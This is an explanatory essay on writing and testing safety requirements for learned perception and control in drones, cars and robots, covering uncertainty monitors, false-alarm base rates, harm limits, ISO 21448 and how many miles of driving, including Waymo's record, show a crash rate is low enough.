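Superialist was much better at finding uncertain flights than unsafe ones. It raised an alarm for 30 of the new flights, of which 27 were uncertain but only 13 were unsafe, and it missed 12 of the 25 unsafe flights. Even a perfect detector of uncertainty would have missed nine of the unsafe flights. But Superialist's alarms came on average 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. That could give a remote pilot time to take over, even while watching several drones.

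### Uncertain moments on the road

In simulated driving, too, high uncertainty often occurs without a failure. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 moments at which a driving model was most uncertain. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other road users, and in the other 17 the uncertainty had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 moments involved collisions, nine more involved unsafe behaviour such as cutting off traffic, and the remaining 84 involved neither. Sixteen in 100 may still be far above the rate of such events at ordinary moments, when collisions are rare.

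*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares ways to predict when a driving model will plan a bad path. Monitors that looked for unusual images or unusual bird's-eye views of the road barely helped. A monitor trained on the planner's internal data, with examples of good and bad plans, did much better.

The same audit shows how a monitor can look better than it is. One test was to predict when the planned heading would be wrong by more than 10 degrees, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from only the command to turn or drive straight scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors scored close to 0.5.

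### Does acting on uncertainty prevent failures?

A system that is unsure can refuse to answer and call a person, slow down, keep further from obstacles, or hand control to a backup. Ataei and Dhiman tested the extra distance with a simulated robot that had to circle a couch while learning how its own controls worked. In simplified form, the robot could make a movement only if

expected safety margin − c × standard deviation ≥ required margin

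The standard deviation measures the robot's uncertainty about the result, and c grows with the probability of staying safe that the engineers require. Among steps where an obstacle limited the robot's movement, 24.2% failed when the robot ignored uncertainty, compared with 0.3% when it used Ataei and Dhiman's combined method with a required probability of 90%.

Uncertainty accounts for only part of this improvement. At a demanded probability of 50%, c is about zero, so the robot again keeps almost no extra distance. Yet the combined method's failure rate at that setting was only 4.4%, probably because several networks together predict the robot's movements better than one. The fall from 4.4% to 0.3% is a fairer measure of the extra distance's effect, and it is still large. For the method with a single main network, the same change in the setting cut the failure rate from 21.7% to 0.9%.

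Seo and colleagues built a safety filter that checks each action a robot arm is about to take and replaces it with a backup if the world model predicts a failure or its prediction is too uncertain. In simulation, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The team ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the filter guards against | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
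|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty, including chance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

A filter that guarded against both known failures and epistemic uncertainty worked better than one that guarded against only known failures or only unfamiliar situations. The comparison with the unfamiliar-situations filter is not quite even, because Seo and colleagues trained it only on successful runs. When the combined filter also counted uncertainty due to chance, failures fell slightly further, but the arm ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts. Running out of time is harmless with wooden blocks, but it could be serious if a surgical robot stopped halfway through a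 procedure.

Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how much uncertainty is too much. They take recorded runs that the model hasn't trained on, note a high uncertainty value from each, and sort these values. With 99 runs and a 5% allowance for false alarms, the threshold would be the 95th smallest value. A new run of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of staying below it. This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many hazards the filter misses. Seo and colleagues add that the model can be wrong even in situations it classifies as familiar.

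An agent may also use information about uncertainty to take more risk. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues trained simulated agents to drive 150 metres behind two slow cars that kept braking. The agents could only accelerate or brake. The researchers hid some of the other vehicles from the agents for short periods and gave one agent an exact code for which vehicles were hidden, which is better information than real uncertainty estimates ever provide.

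The informed agent braked 57% of the time, compared with 70% for the uninformed agent, and kept an average of 29 metres from the car ahead instead of 38. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally drives faster while accounting for risks. But according to their appendix, it finished 33% of its runs in the mixed test, 25 percentage points fewer than the uninformed agent. When all other vehicles were hidden, the uninformed agent braked 95% of the time and usually waited until time ran out.

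The reward may explain why the informed agent drove this way. Each metre of progress earned it 3 to 5 points and a failure lost it 50, about 10 to 17 metres' worth, although a crash also stopped it from earning more. Knowing which vehicles were hidden may have helped the agent collect points without making it more careful. The experiment is weak evidence about collisions, because "failure" included running out of time and it compared only one selected agent of each kind.

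### What is an alarm worth?

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 100,000 frames that each contain a pedestrian, and misses the pedestrian in 1% of them. A monitor flags 80% of the misses and 5% of the frames in which the detector is right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector missed the person | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Detector found the person | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
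| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The monitor fails to flag 200 misses and raises 4,950 false alarms. Only 800 of its 5,750 alarms, or about 14%, are real, because correct frames are so much more common than misses. If a better detector missed only 0.1% of people, under 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Khatiri and colleagues designed their courses to cause trouble, so their figure of 50–74% may not hold for ordinary flights, where trouble is rarer.

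The count also leaves out empty roads. At the same 5% rate, a monitor checking 30 camera frames a second would raise 5,400 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require three flagged frames in a row before the car reacts. If flags on successive frames were independent, this would cut false alarms to about 13 an hour, but the monitor would catch only 51% of the people the detector missed for three frames.

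*AutoAgent0* (2026) illustrates the danger of requiring an uncertainty warning to last for three updates. In a simulation, a car had a pedestrian in its lane, but the warning never lasted that long, and the car hit the pedestrian. Two conventional safety methods avoided the collision. The paper promotes a rival system, and one selected encounter cannot show how often the rule fails in this way.

Braking at every alarm would be dangerous too. Suppose two cars travel at 45 mph, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes hard when no one is in the road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of about 27 mph. Gentler braking reduces this danger, but it also protects pedestrians less when the alarm is correct. After many false alarms, a driver may also switch the system off.

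The monitor is still useful. A frame it doesn't flag has a 0.2% chance of being a miss, instead of 1%. A car could slow gently at an alarm and brake hard only if its radar also detected something. Engineers could also check the flagged frames by hand and add the real misses to the training data.

But responding to alarms doesn't help with the 200 misses that raise no alarm. They could be 200 people missed for one frame each, which may not matter, or two people missed for 100 frames each, whom the car might hit. To find out which, engineers need recordings with every pedestrian marked, and tests of the whole car. They also need a limit on harm to compare the results with. If the Honda CR-V's detector was confident that the road was empty when the dummy wore reflective strips, a monitor that relied on the detector's scores would have raised no alarm.

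## How can a requirement keep the limit on harm apart from the handling of uncertainty?

Safety engineers start with the harm and work towards the parts of the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual order for critical systems such as aircraft autopilots. Engineers describe the system's surroundings, write down what the system should achieve there, look for ways this could lead to harm, and only then write safety requirements. Next they check that the requirements cover every hazard they found, specify and build the system, verify it, and set out the whole argument in a safety case. A carmaker that starts by requiring a detector confidence above 0.95 is instead setting a requirement on one part and hoping that the car will be safe as a result. In the usual order, that threshold would come much later.

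### From the harm to the detector

The same order works for the emergency brake. The figures here are invented. The harm is death or serious injury to people the car hits, or to people in vehicles that collide because the car stopped unnecessarily.

Bloomfield and Rushby look for hazards in the system's surroundings. A car closing on a person without braking is a hazard, and so is a car braking hard when the road ahead is empty and another car is close behind. A misplaced bounding box in a camera image is not yet a hazard. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it could hurt frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it uses. In a factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

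Somebody then has to set the tolerable limit. Suppose a regulator allows one pedestrian death or serious injury per 100 million miles in cases where full braking could have prevented the collision, and one serious injury per 100 million miles from needless stops. Neither limit covers a child who runs out 15 metres ahead of a car at 45 mph, because no detector could save the child. The regulator has to accept that risk openly or require lower speeds.

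The limit also needs an operational design domain, such as public roads at up to 45 mph, in daylight or darkness, in dry weather or rain, with pedestrians in any clothing. "Any clothing" includes the reflective strips that roadworkers wear, even if nobody has thought of testing them. The carmaker could make its task easier by excluding darkness, but people would still walk along dark roads, so the car would have to warn its driver that the brake doesn't work in the dark.

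To divide the duty among components, the engineers need to know how often the brake has to act. Suppose that once in a million miles the driver fails to react to a person in the car's path and full braking could still prevent a collision. That makes 100 encounters in 100 million miles. If half of the collisions would kill or seriously injure the person, the car may fail in two of the 100 encounters. The engineers might share out the 2% like this:

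2% = 1% (detector) + 0.5% (decision to brake) + 0.5% (brakes and tyres)

Adding the shares is cautious because it counts one collision twice when two parts fail in the same encounter. But it assumes that every collision results from a failure of at least one part. Burton and McDermid (2023) warn in *Closing the gaps* that complex systems can also fail through interactions between their parts, so the team must also test the whole car.

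The requirement also needs to state how soon the detector must find the person. At 45 mph, the car needs about 25 metres to brake to a stop, and it travels another 10 metres before braking if the electronics take half a second to respond. In at least 99 of 100 encounters, the detector must therefore find the person by the time the car is 35 metres away.

A similar calculation limits needless stops. If one in 100 of them seriously injures somebody, the car may make at most one per million miles. The forerunner of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2019) included an example of how to define and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for emergency brakes.

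The engineers can decide only now whether an uncertainty estimate would help. Suppose the detector finds the person too late in 3% of encounters, when the limit is 1%. They could retrain it, add a radar or lower the car's speed. They could also add a monitor that flags doubtful pictures, so that the car slows down early. If the monitor prevents 70% of the collisions these failures would cause, the remaining rate is 0.9%, which is within the limit. The engineers can then judge the monitor by how many collisions it prevents.

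The monitor creates a new hazard, because the car will also slow down after false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in aircraft, where engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails. The engineers repeat the analysis until the results stop changing.

### Three linked statements

For the brake, the result might read as follows:

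1. Limit on harm: within the stated operational design domain, cars with this brake shall kill or seriously injure at most one pedestrian per 100 million miles in encounters where full braking could have prevented the collision. Needless braking shall seriously injure at most one person per 100 million miles.
2. Component duty: within 0.2 seconds of a camera picture of a kind on the agreed list of unfamiliar inputs, the brake controller shall stop treating "no person found" as evidence that the road is clear. It shall slow the car gently, and brake hard if the radar detects an object in the car's path.
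3. Demand on the evidence: before sale, the carmaker shall show with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit on harm. It shall report separate results for darkness and rain, and people outside the design team shall choose some of the test scenarios.

The component duty is meant to help the car meet the limit on harm, and the detector's 35-metre deadline would be another such duty. Each statement replaces at least one of the faulty requirements.

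| Statement | What it replaces | How to test it | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | "Have no known unreasonable risk" and "be safe in uncertain conditions" | Count collisions and needless stops on a track, in simulation and on the road | Change the car or restrict where it operates |
| Component duty | "Act only when detector confidence exceeds 0.95" | Feed listed pictures to the controller and time its response | Change the controller or the monitor |
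| Demand on the evidence | "Minimise uncertainty about harmful outcomes" | Have an assessor check the number, variety and independence of the tests | Collect more or better evidence |

Without the word "known", a carmaker gains nothing by skipping its night tests, because it would fail the evidence requirement and the limit on harm would still apply to its cars at night. A list of roads, speeds and weather replaces "uncertain conditions". The old threshold only restricted braking, whereas the component duty specifies what the car does when the camera may be wrong. "Minimise" also gets a stopping point, though choosing a sensible one is a separate problem.

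The limit on harm and the demand on the evidence are separate requirements, even though testers can only find out whether a car is within the limit by collecting evidence. A car refused because the evidence was too thin might be approved after more test runs, but more runs won't help a car that keeps hitting the dummy. The component duty is separate too, because a controller could respond perfectly to every picture on the list while the detector confidently missed a roadworker in a picture that looked ordinary.

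### Three places where uncertainty enters

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, locate uncertainty in the specification, in the model's performance and in the argument that the system is safe. They start from a "safety contract", which in symbols is

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) means that the engineers' assumptions hold for input i, M(i) is the model's output, and G is the guarantee about that output. For a car's camera, A might be that the lens is clean and the car is on a suitable road, and G might be that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. No realistic model meets such a contract every time, so Burton and Herd count a model as acceptably safe if the probability that G holds, given A, is high enough, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. For the brake's detector,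 "high enough" would be 99%.

Uncertainty in the specification affects every step from naming the harm to dividing the duty. The engineers may have overlooked a hazard or described the roads badly. They may also be unable to say exactly who counts as a pedestrian, such as whether the word covers someone on a scooter or someone lying in the road. For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd suggest either restricting the environment or simplifying the task to finding all obstacles, human or not.

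Uncertainty in performance affects the component duty. A trained model may react unpredictably to something new, or treat two similar pictures differently. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could help, but Burton and Herd find gaps in the case for one. Engineers can't define unfamiliar inputs without first defining the familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so the monitor's performance is hard to measure, and nobody may know how many of the detector's errors they cause. The component duty above therefore refers to an agreed list, which might include a covered lens, thick fog and an overturned lorry. The list is bound to be incomplete, but the limit on harm still applies to whatever it omits.

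Uncertainty in the assurance argument affects what evidence is required. The tests may be too few or unlike real roads, or they may measure the wrong thing. Engineers often test a property such as resistance to image noise and infer that the car will hit fewer people. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) say it is often unclear how such measures relate to safety requirements, or what values would be good enough.

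If the evidence never becomes convincing, Burton and Herd would let the team renegotiate the detector's requirement with the people responsible for the whole system. If a radar catches half of the people whom the detector finds too late, for example, the detector's allowance can rise from 1% to 2% without changing the limit on harm. With only a confidence threshold, the team would have no such way to tell which relaxations were acceptable.

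### What the later work changed

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the safety argument into two claims. One is that the system does its job when the assumptions hold, and the other is that it still avoids harm when they don't. They express an opinion about each claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

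belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One example is a model that recognises construction signs so that a motorway autopilot can hand control back to the driver. It recognised 500 signs and missed 10, which gives a belief of 0.977, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.004. If it had recognised 50 and missed one, the success rate would still have been 98%, but the uncertainty would have been 0.038, about ten times as high. The notation therefore separates how often the model fails from how uncertain that failure rate is.

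Their overall result needs some care, though. Herd and colleagues put the chance that the camera is working within its limits at 91%, and suppose that they know nothing about what happens otherwise. They then calculate an expected 98% chance that the function meets its safety requirement, with a lower bound of about 90%. Their own table gives the unknown case a 50% chance of success, and with that figure the ordinary rule of probability gives

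0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

The method seems to reach 98% by assigning the unknown case a rate derived from the known one. Knowing nothing about a faulty camera then hardly affects the expected value, but it does affect the lower bound, which was 96% for the model's sign recognition alone. An engineer should therefore compare the lower bound with the limit.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) replaces the single contract with one for each situation. Combining rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night gives eight situations. Each new observation from the road updates only the situations in which it may have occurred, so a bad record at night remains visible even when the daytime record is good.

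This method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. Suppose a detector misses 90% of people in reflective strips, such as roadworkers, at night and 3% of everyone else. If one person in 50 wears strips, the overall rate at night is about 5%, and engineers can't tell from that figure that the detector misses most roadworkers. They can add clothing as a condition if they think of it. But ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, and many of them would have very few observations.

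### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 numbers the four areas of its grid of known and unknown scenarios.

| Area | Scenario | How a scenario can leave the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The car or its surroundings change for the worse |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Engineers change the car or restrict its use |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Somebody discovers the scenario, which moves it to Area 2 |
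| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Somebody tests it and finds no problem, which moves it to Area 1 |

Hazard and knowledge are separate axes because a scenario can move along one without moving along the other. When IIHS researchers tested the Honda CR-V, its trouble with reflective strips moved, for them, from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous). Engineers can also move a scenario from Area 3 to Area 4 (unknown and not hazardous) without noticing. For example, a radar they add to cope with fog may also detect roadworkers whom the camera misses at night.

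The standard requires work on both axes. It has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on unknown ones. The clause on known scenarios includes an evaluation of the risk that remains from hazardous ones, so a hazardous scenario can stay in Area 2 if it is rare enough or does little enough harm. Burton and McDermid explain that, for unknown scenarios, engineers have to argue that hazardous ones are sufficiently unlikely to remain. The standard gives no guidance on how to set a number for "sufficiently".

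McDermid and colleagues say the standard sets out the need to reduce uncertainty when a system operates in a complex and only partly knowable environment. This fairly describes much of the work the standard requires, but its definition of safety does not include reducing uncertainty.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton connect their two claims to the four areas by treating scenarios as known if the assumptions hold and unknown if they don't. The match is loose. Thick fog may violate the assumptions made for a brake even though engineers know about fog, and a roadworker on an ordinary dark road may satisfy them all before anyone has noticed the trouble with reflective strips. Keeping "outside the assumptions" apart from "unknown" matters in practice because a car can detect fog and slow down, but its makers can't give it a list of situations they haven't thought of.

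### Connecting the detector's errors to the limit on the car

An uncertainty wrapper is software around a learned model that estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong, given conditions such as fog. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), Schneider, Reich and colleagues want vehicles to use such estimates to adjust their behaviour, for example by leaving bigger gaps in a convoy. If a wrapper estimates that a detector has a 0.5% chance of missing a person in clear weather and a 5% chance in fog, a car could slow from 45 to 30 mph in fog. This would cut its stopping distance from 25 to about 11 metres and give the detector more time to find each person.

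Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are often so high that a system would react too often, and mention combining estimates from several moments as one remedy. The wrapper also depends on the assumption that the conditions it measures account for the errors. If it measures fog but not clothing, it will give the clear-weather estimate for a roadworker on a clear night.

Engineers can also base a monitor on a safety objective. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn this objective into a rule that a computer checks constantly, by comparing the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

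However, Ferreira and colleagues consider it too conservative for an emergency brake to stop the car for everything a laser detects, and raw camera pixels don't show whether a shape is a person. They conclude that engineers have to monitor the learned detector itself. They also suggest finding out when its errors are hazardous, because unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. A car at 20 mph can stop in about 5 metres, so it may not matter if the detector misses a person 60 metres away in one picture. At 45 mph, missing a person 36 metres away leaves almost no room for another error.

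Such a monitor works only if the hazard analysis has found the dangerous situations and the car can recognise them. Speed is easy to measure, but if the only measurement of a person's distance comes from the camera that missed the person, the monitor has no distance to check.

Perception contracts start with a range of possible errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines such a contract by two properties. "Conformance" means that the perception system's outputs stay within the stated range in the stated conditions. "Correctness" means that the controller keeps the car within a set of safe states for every output in that range. If both hold and the car starts in a safe state, it stays safe, even though nobody knows which error will occur next.

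Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and measures its distance from a person with an error of up to 3 metres. A reading of 28 metres could mean a true distance of 25, so the controller has to brake by then. If the error can reach 10 metres in fog, it has to brake at a reading of 35. Greater uncertainty makes the car brake earlier but doesn't change the limit on harm.

Miao and colleagues apply the contract in reverse while the car is driving. Their method computes which true states could have produced each reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. They tested this in simulation on cruise control systems that used cameras to stay in lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) where the original system had become unsafe, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average.

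They attributed the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance. They had learned the range of errors from data with a neural network, and the range did not always contain the true state. The guarantee is therefore no stronger than the evidence for conformance, which belongs under the third of the brake's statements. Missed pedestrians are a harder problem for this kind of contract. If a detector may report nobody when a person is 25 metres away, "nobody there" has to be one of the outputs in the range. A controller that always acted on the riskiest possibility would then brake on every empty road. To avoid this, an engineer has to use probabilities or add a second sensor.

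### What if nobody can specify the detector's task?

This may seem to require a complete specification, which a learned detector lacks. If nobody can describe every picture that contains a person, the requirement "find the person in 99 of 100 encounters" may be less precise than it looks.

The limit on the car does not depend on a description of objects in pixels. Miao and colleagues count a car as having left its lane when it is at least half the lane's width from the lane's centre. A tester can check this without knowing anything about the network that finds the lane markings. Similarly, a tester can see whether a car on a test track hits the dummy without defining a person in pixels.

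Engineers can also rely for safety on a part that they understand better than the learned component. Schneider and colleagues recommend moving responsibility for safety from the learned component to other channels, with a simple, conventionally built channel as the last line of defence. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a part a guard. Nuclear plants, for example, have protection systems that keep pressure, temperature and flow within set limits, so their designers don't need detailed measurements of the core.

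This answers the objection better for some systems than for others. A car-park shuttle at walking pace can stop for every obstacle, so a laser sensor and a simple rule may be enough to protect people from it. On a 45 mph road, a guard that stopped for everything would itself be dangerous, and one that could tell people from shadows and plastic bags would probably need machine learning too. The carmaker can still set the limit on harm and measure collisions, but the car may have no fully understood part that can keep it within that limit. The carmaker would then have to rely more on tests of the whole car, or accept lower speeds and fewer roads.

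Setting requirements for the whole system is also difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to problems in the requirements themselves or in earlier steps such as hazard analysis. The engineers of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor.

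The method also requires somebody to know what the system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers of general-purpose models usually don't, because other companies build those models into many kinds of products. A company that uses a language model to check prescriptions can set a limit on how many patients get a harmful dose, but the model's developer may not know that the model is being used this way.

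## How much evidence shows that the limit on harm is met?

A requirement that testers can apply must state a maximum rate of harm and the level of confidence needed to show that the system stays below it. For the emergency brake, the maximum rate was one pedestrian killed or seriously injured per 100 million miles, and the required confidence was 95%.

### A test in which nobody gets hurt

Suppose a robot has worked for t hours without hurting anyone. Its true rate of harm, r per hour, could still be well above zero, because a robot that hurts somebody once in 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of getting through any 1,000 hours without doing so. If harms happen independently and at a constant rate, then

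chance of no harm in t hours = e^(−r × t)

The tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−r × t) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / t ≈ 3 / t

A higher rate would have made the clean record even less likely, so the tester can rule out every rate above 3/t with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/t.

This means that a robot whose true rate is exactly 3/t would get a clean record by luck one time in twenty, not that the tested robot has a 95% chance of being safe. If a regulator tested 100 robots with that rate, about five would pass. The share of passing robots that are within the limit also depends on how many good ones the manufacturers submit.

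The formula assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of actual use, that somebody notices and records every harm, and that neither the robot nor its surroundings change. It also assumes independence, which fails if one software fault can make a whole fleet misbehave at once. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call ensuring statistical validity "a very demanding process" even for modest failure rates. Testers have to draw their cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system; haphazard use is not enough. They also have to rule out effects that build up over time, such as memory slowly filling up.

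### Shown safe, shown unsafe, not shown

Imagine three robots that must each cause at most one harm per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Robot | Record | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 5 harms in 1 million hours | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Shown unsafe |
| Surgical robot | No harm in 1,000 hours | 0 | 3 × 10⁻³ | Not shown |
| Warehouse robot | No harm in 4 million hours | 0 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Shown safe |

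The delivery robot's lower bound is the rate of harm that would give it only a 5% chance of causing five or more harms in a million hours. That rate is about twice the limit, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the robot's record. The evidence shows that the warehouse robot is safe because even its upper bound is below the limit.

For the surgical robot, the limit lies between the two bounds, so the record doesn't show whether the robot meets it. The robot may be the safest of the three. It may also be a thousand times worse than the limit allows, since a robot that bad would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. "Not shown" describes the evidence, and a regulator would be wrong to read it as "unsafe" or as "no problems found".

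A system can be well within the limit and still get the verdict "not shown". If the warehouse robot had hurt one person in its 4 million hours, its estimated rate of harm would be a quarter of the limit, but the upper bound would rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the verdict would change to "not shown". The shortest test a robot could pass is 3 million hours without harm. A robot whose true rate of harm is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in that time and failing the test.

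Its maker could then extend the test, since one harm in 4.7 million hours or two in 6.3 million would also be enough. But the maker has to plan for this from the start and set a stricter threshold to compensate. If the maker keeps the original threshold, continues after each harm and checks again at those two points, a robot exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

### 275 million miles without a death

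In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial with failure probability F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸:

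n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

The shortcut gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

The number of miles needed depends heavily on the claim being tested and the confidence required. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and using that standard here would cut the distance to about 64 million miles. A target of one-tenth the human death rate would raise it to 2.75 billion. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is low enough, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

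It takes much less driving to show that a limit is met for more common harms. The injury rate from police and other records was 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries would need to drive about 4 million miles to show that it matches that rate. Kalra and Paddock call the no-failure figures a lower limit, pointing out that a fleet would almost certainly injure somebody while proving that it was any safer. They concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving alone before selling them.

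### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

Since then, Waymo, the robotaxi company backed by Alphabet, has driven nearly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo drove those miles with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about test driving before sale still stands.

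Waymo compares its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Is Waymo's rate shown to be lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | Yes |
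| Crash with a death | Not compared | Not compared | No |

Waymo's percentages imply only three crashes in the third row, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 per million miles. That is still only about a seventh of the human rate, so a short run of luck doesn't explain the result. The count may rise, though, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it gets the police report.

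Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, people driving 271 million miles would cause about three deaths. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million required, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The requirement also depends on the benchmark. If the human rate were 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 250 million miles without a death would be enough. The national rate includes motorways and motorcycles, so it is a poor standard for robotaxis on city streets.

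The totals obscure differences in the evidence between cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Three divided by 8.6 gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the local human rate of 0.22, so the record there is also "not shown". In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash give a bound of 0.045, far below the human rate of 0.15. The result for Austin depends on the interval used. The same calculation gives a bound of 0.14, below the human rate of 0.17, but Waymo's slightly stricter interval uses 3.7 instead of 3, which raises the bound to about 0.175.

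Results also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, but this difference is not statistically significant.

The IIHS separately compared Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than human drivers, which is a good reason not to assume that a result from one city holds in another. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin cover different years and count crashes with injuries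 or airbag deployments, so the two results don't contradict each other.

All of this evidence applies to Waymo's operational design domain. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says it has too few motorway miles for a comparison and that its cities get no appreciable snow.

Whether evidence can show that the limit is met also depends on the limit chosen. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of all local drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. British law requires self-driving cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way. Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" through a safety case before each release, and says the comparison is not meant to settle that question.

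### What a software update does to the count

The 271 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and more than one generation of hardware. Pooled together, they show how the service has affected road safety so far, but they don't separately measure the safety of the current version, which is the one passengers ride with now.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. If Waymo had driven 10 million miles with a new version and had no serious crash, the upper bound for that version alone would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. The version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to bring the bound below the human rate. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so that might take a month. At 4 million miles a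 week, 275 million miles would take well over a year, and no version is likely to last that long.

Restarting the count from zero after every update discards a lot of information, because most of the software and nearly all of the roads stay the same. But carrying over the whole count assumes that the update made nothing worse.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. These models fit a trend to the failures of software that engineers keep repairing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models could be valuable for planning tests, provided somebody keeps checking and recalibrating the predictions. They are right to make only this modest claim, because the failures they counted were occasions when a human driver took over, most of which would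 presumably have hurt nobody, and a smooth trend can't be used to predict which update will make the software worse.

### Getting by with fewer miles

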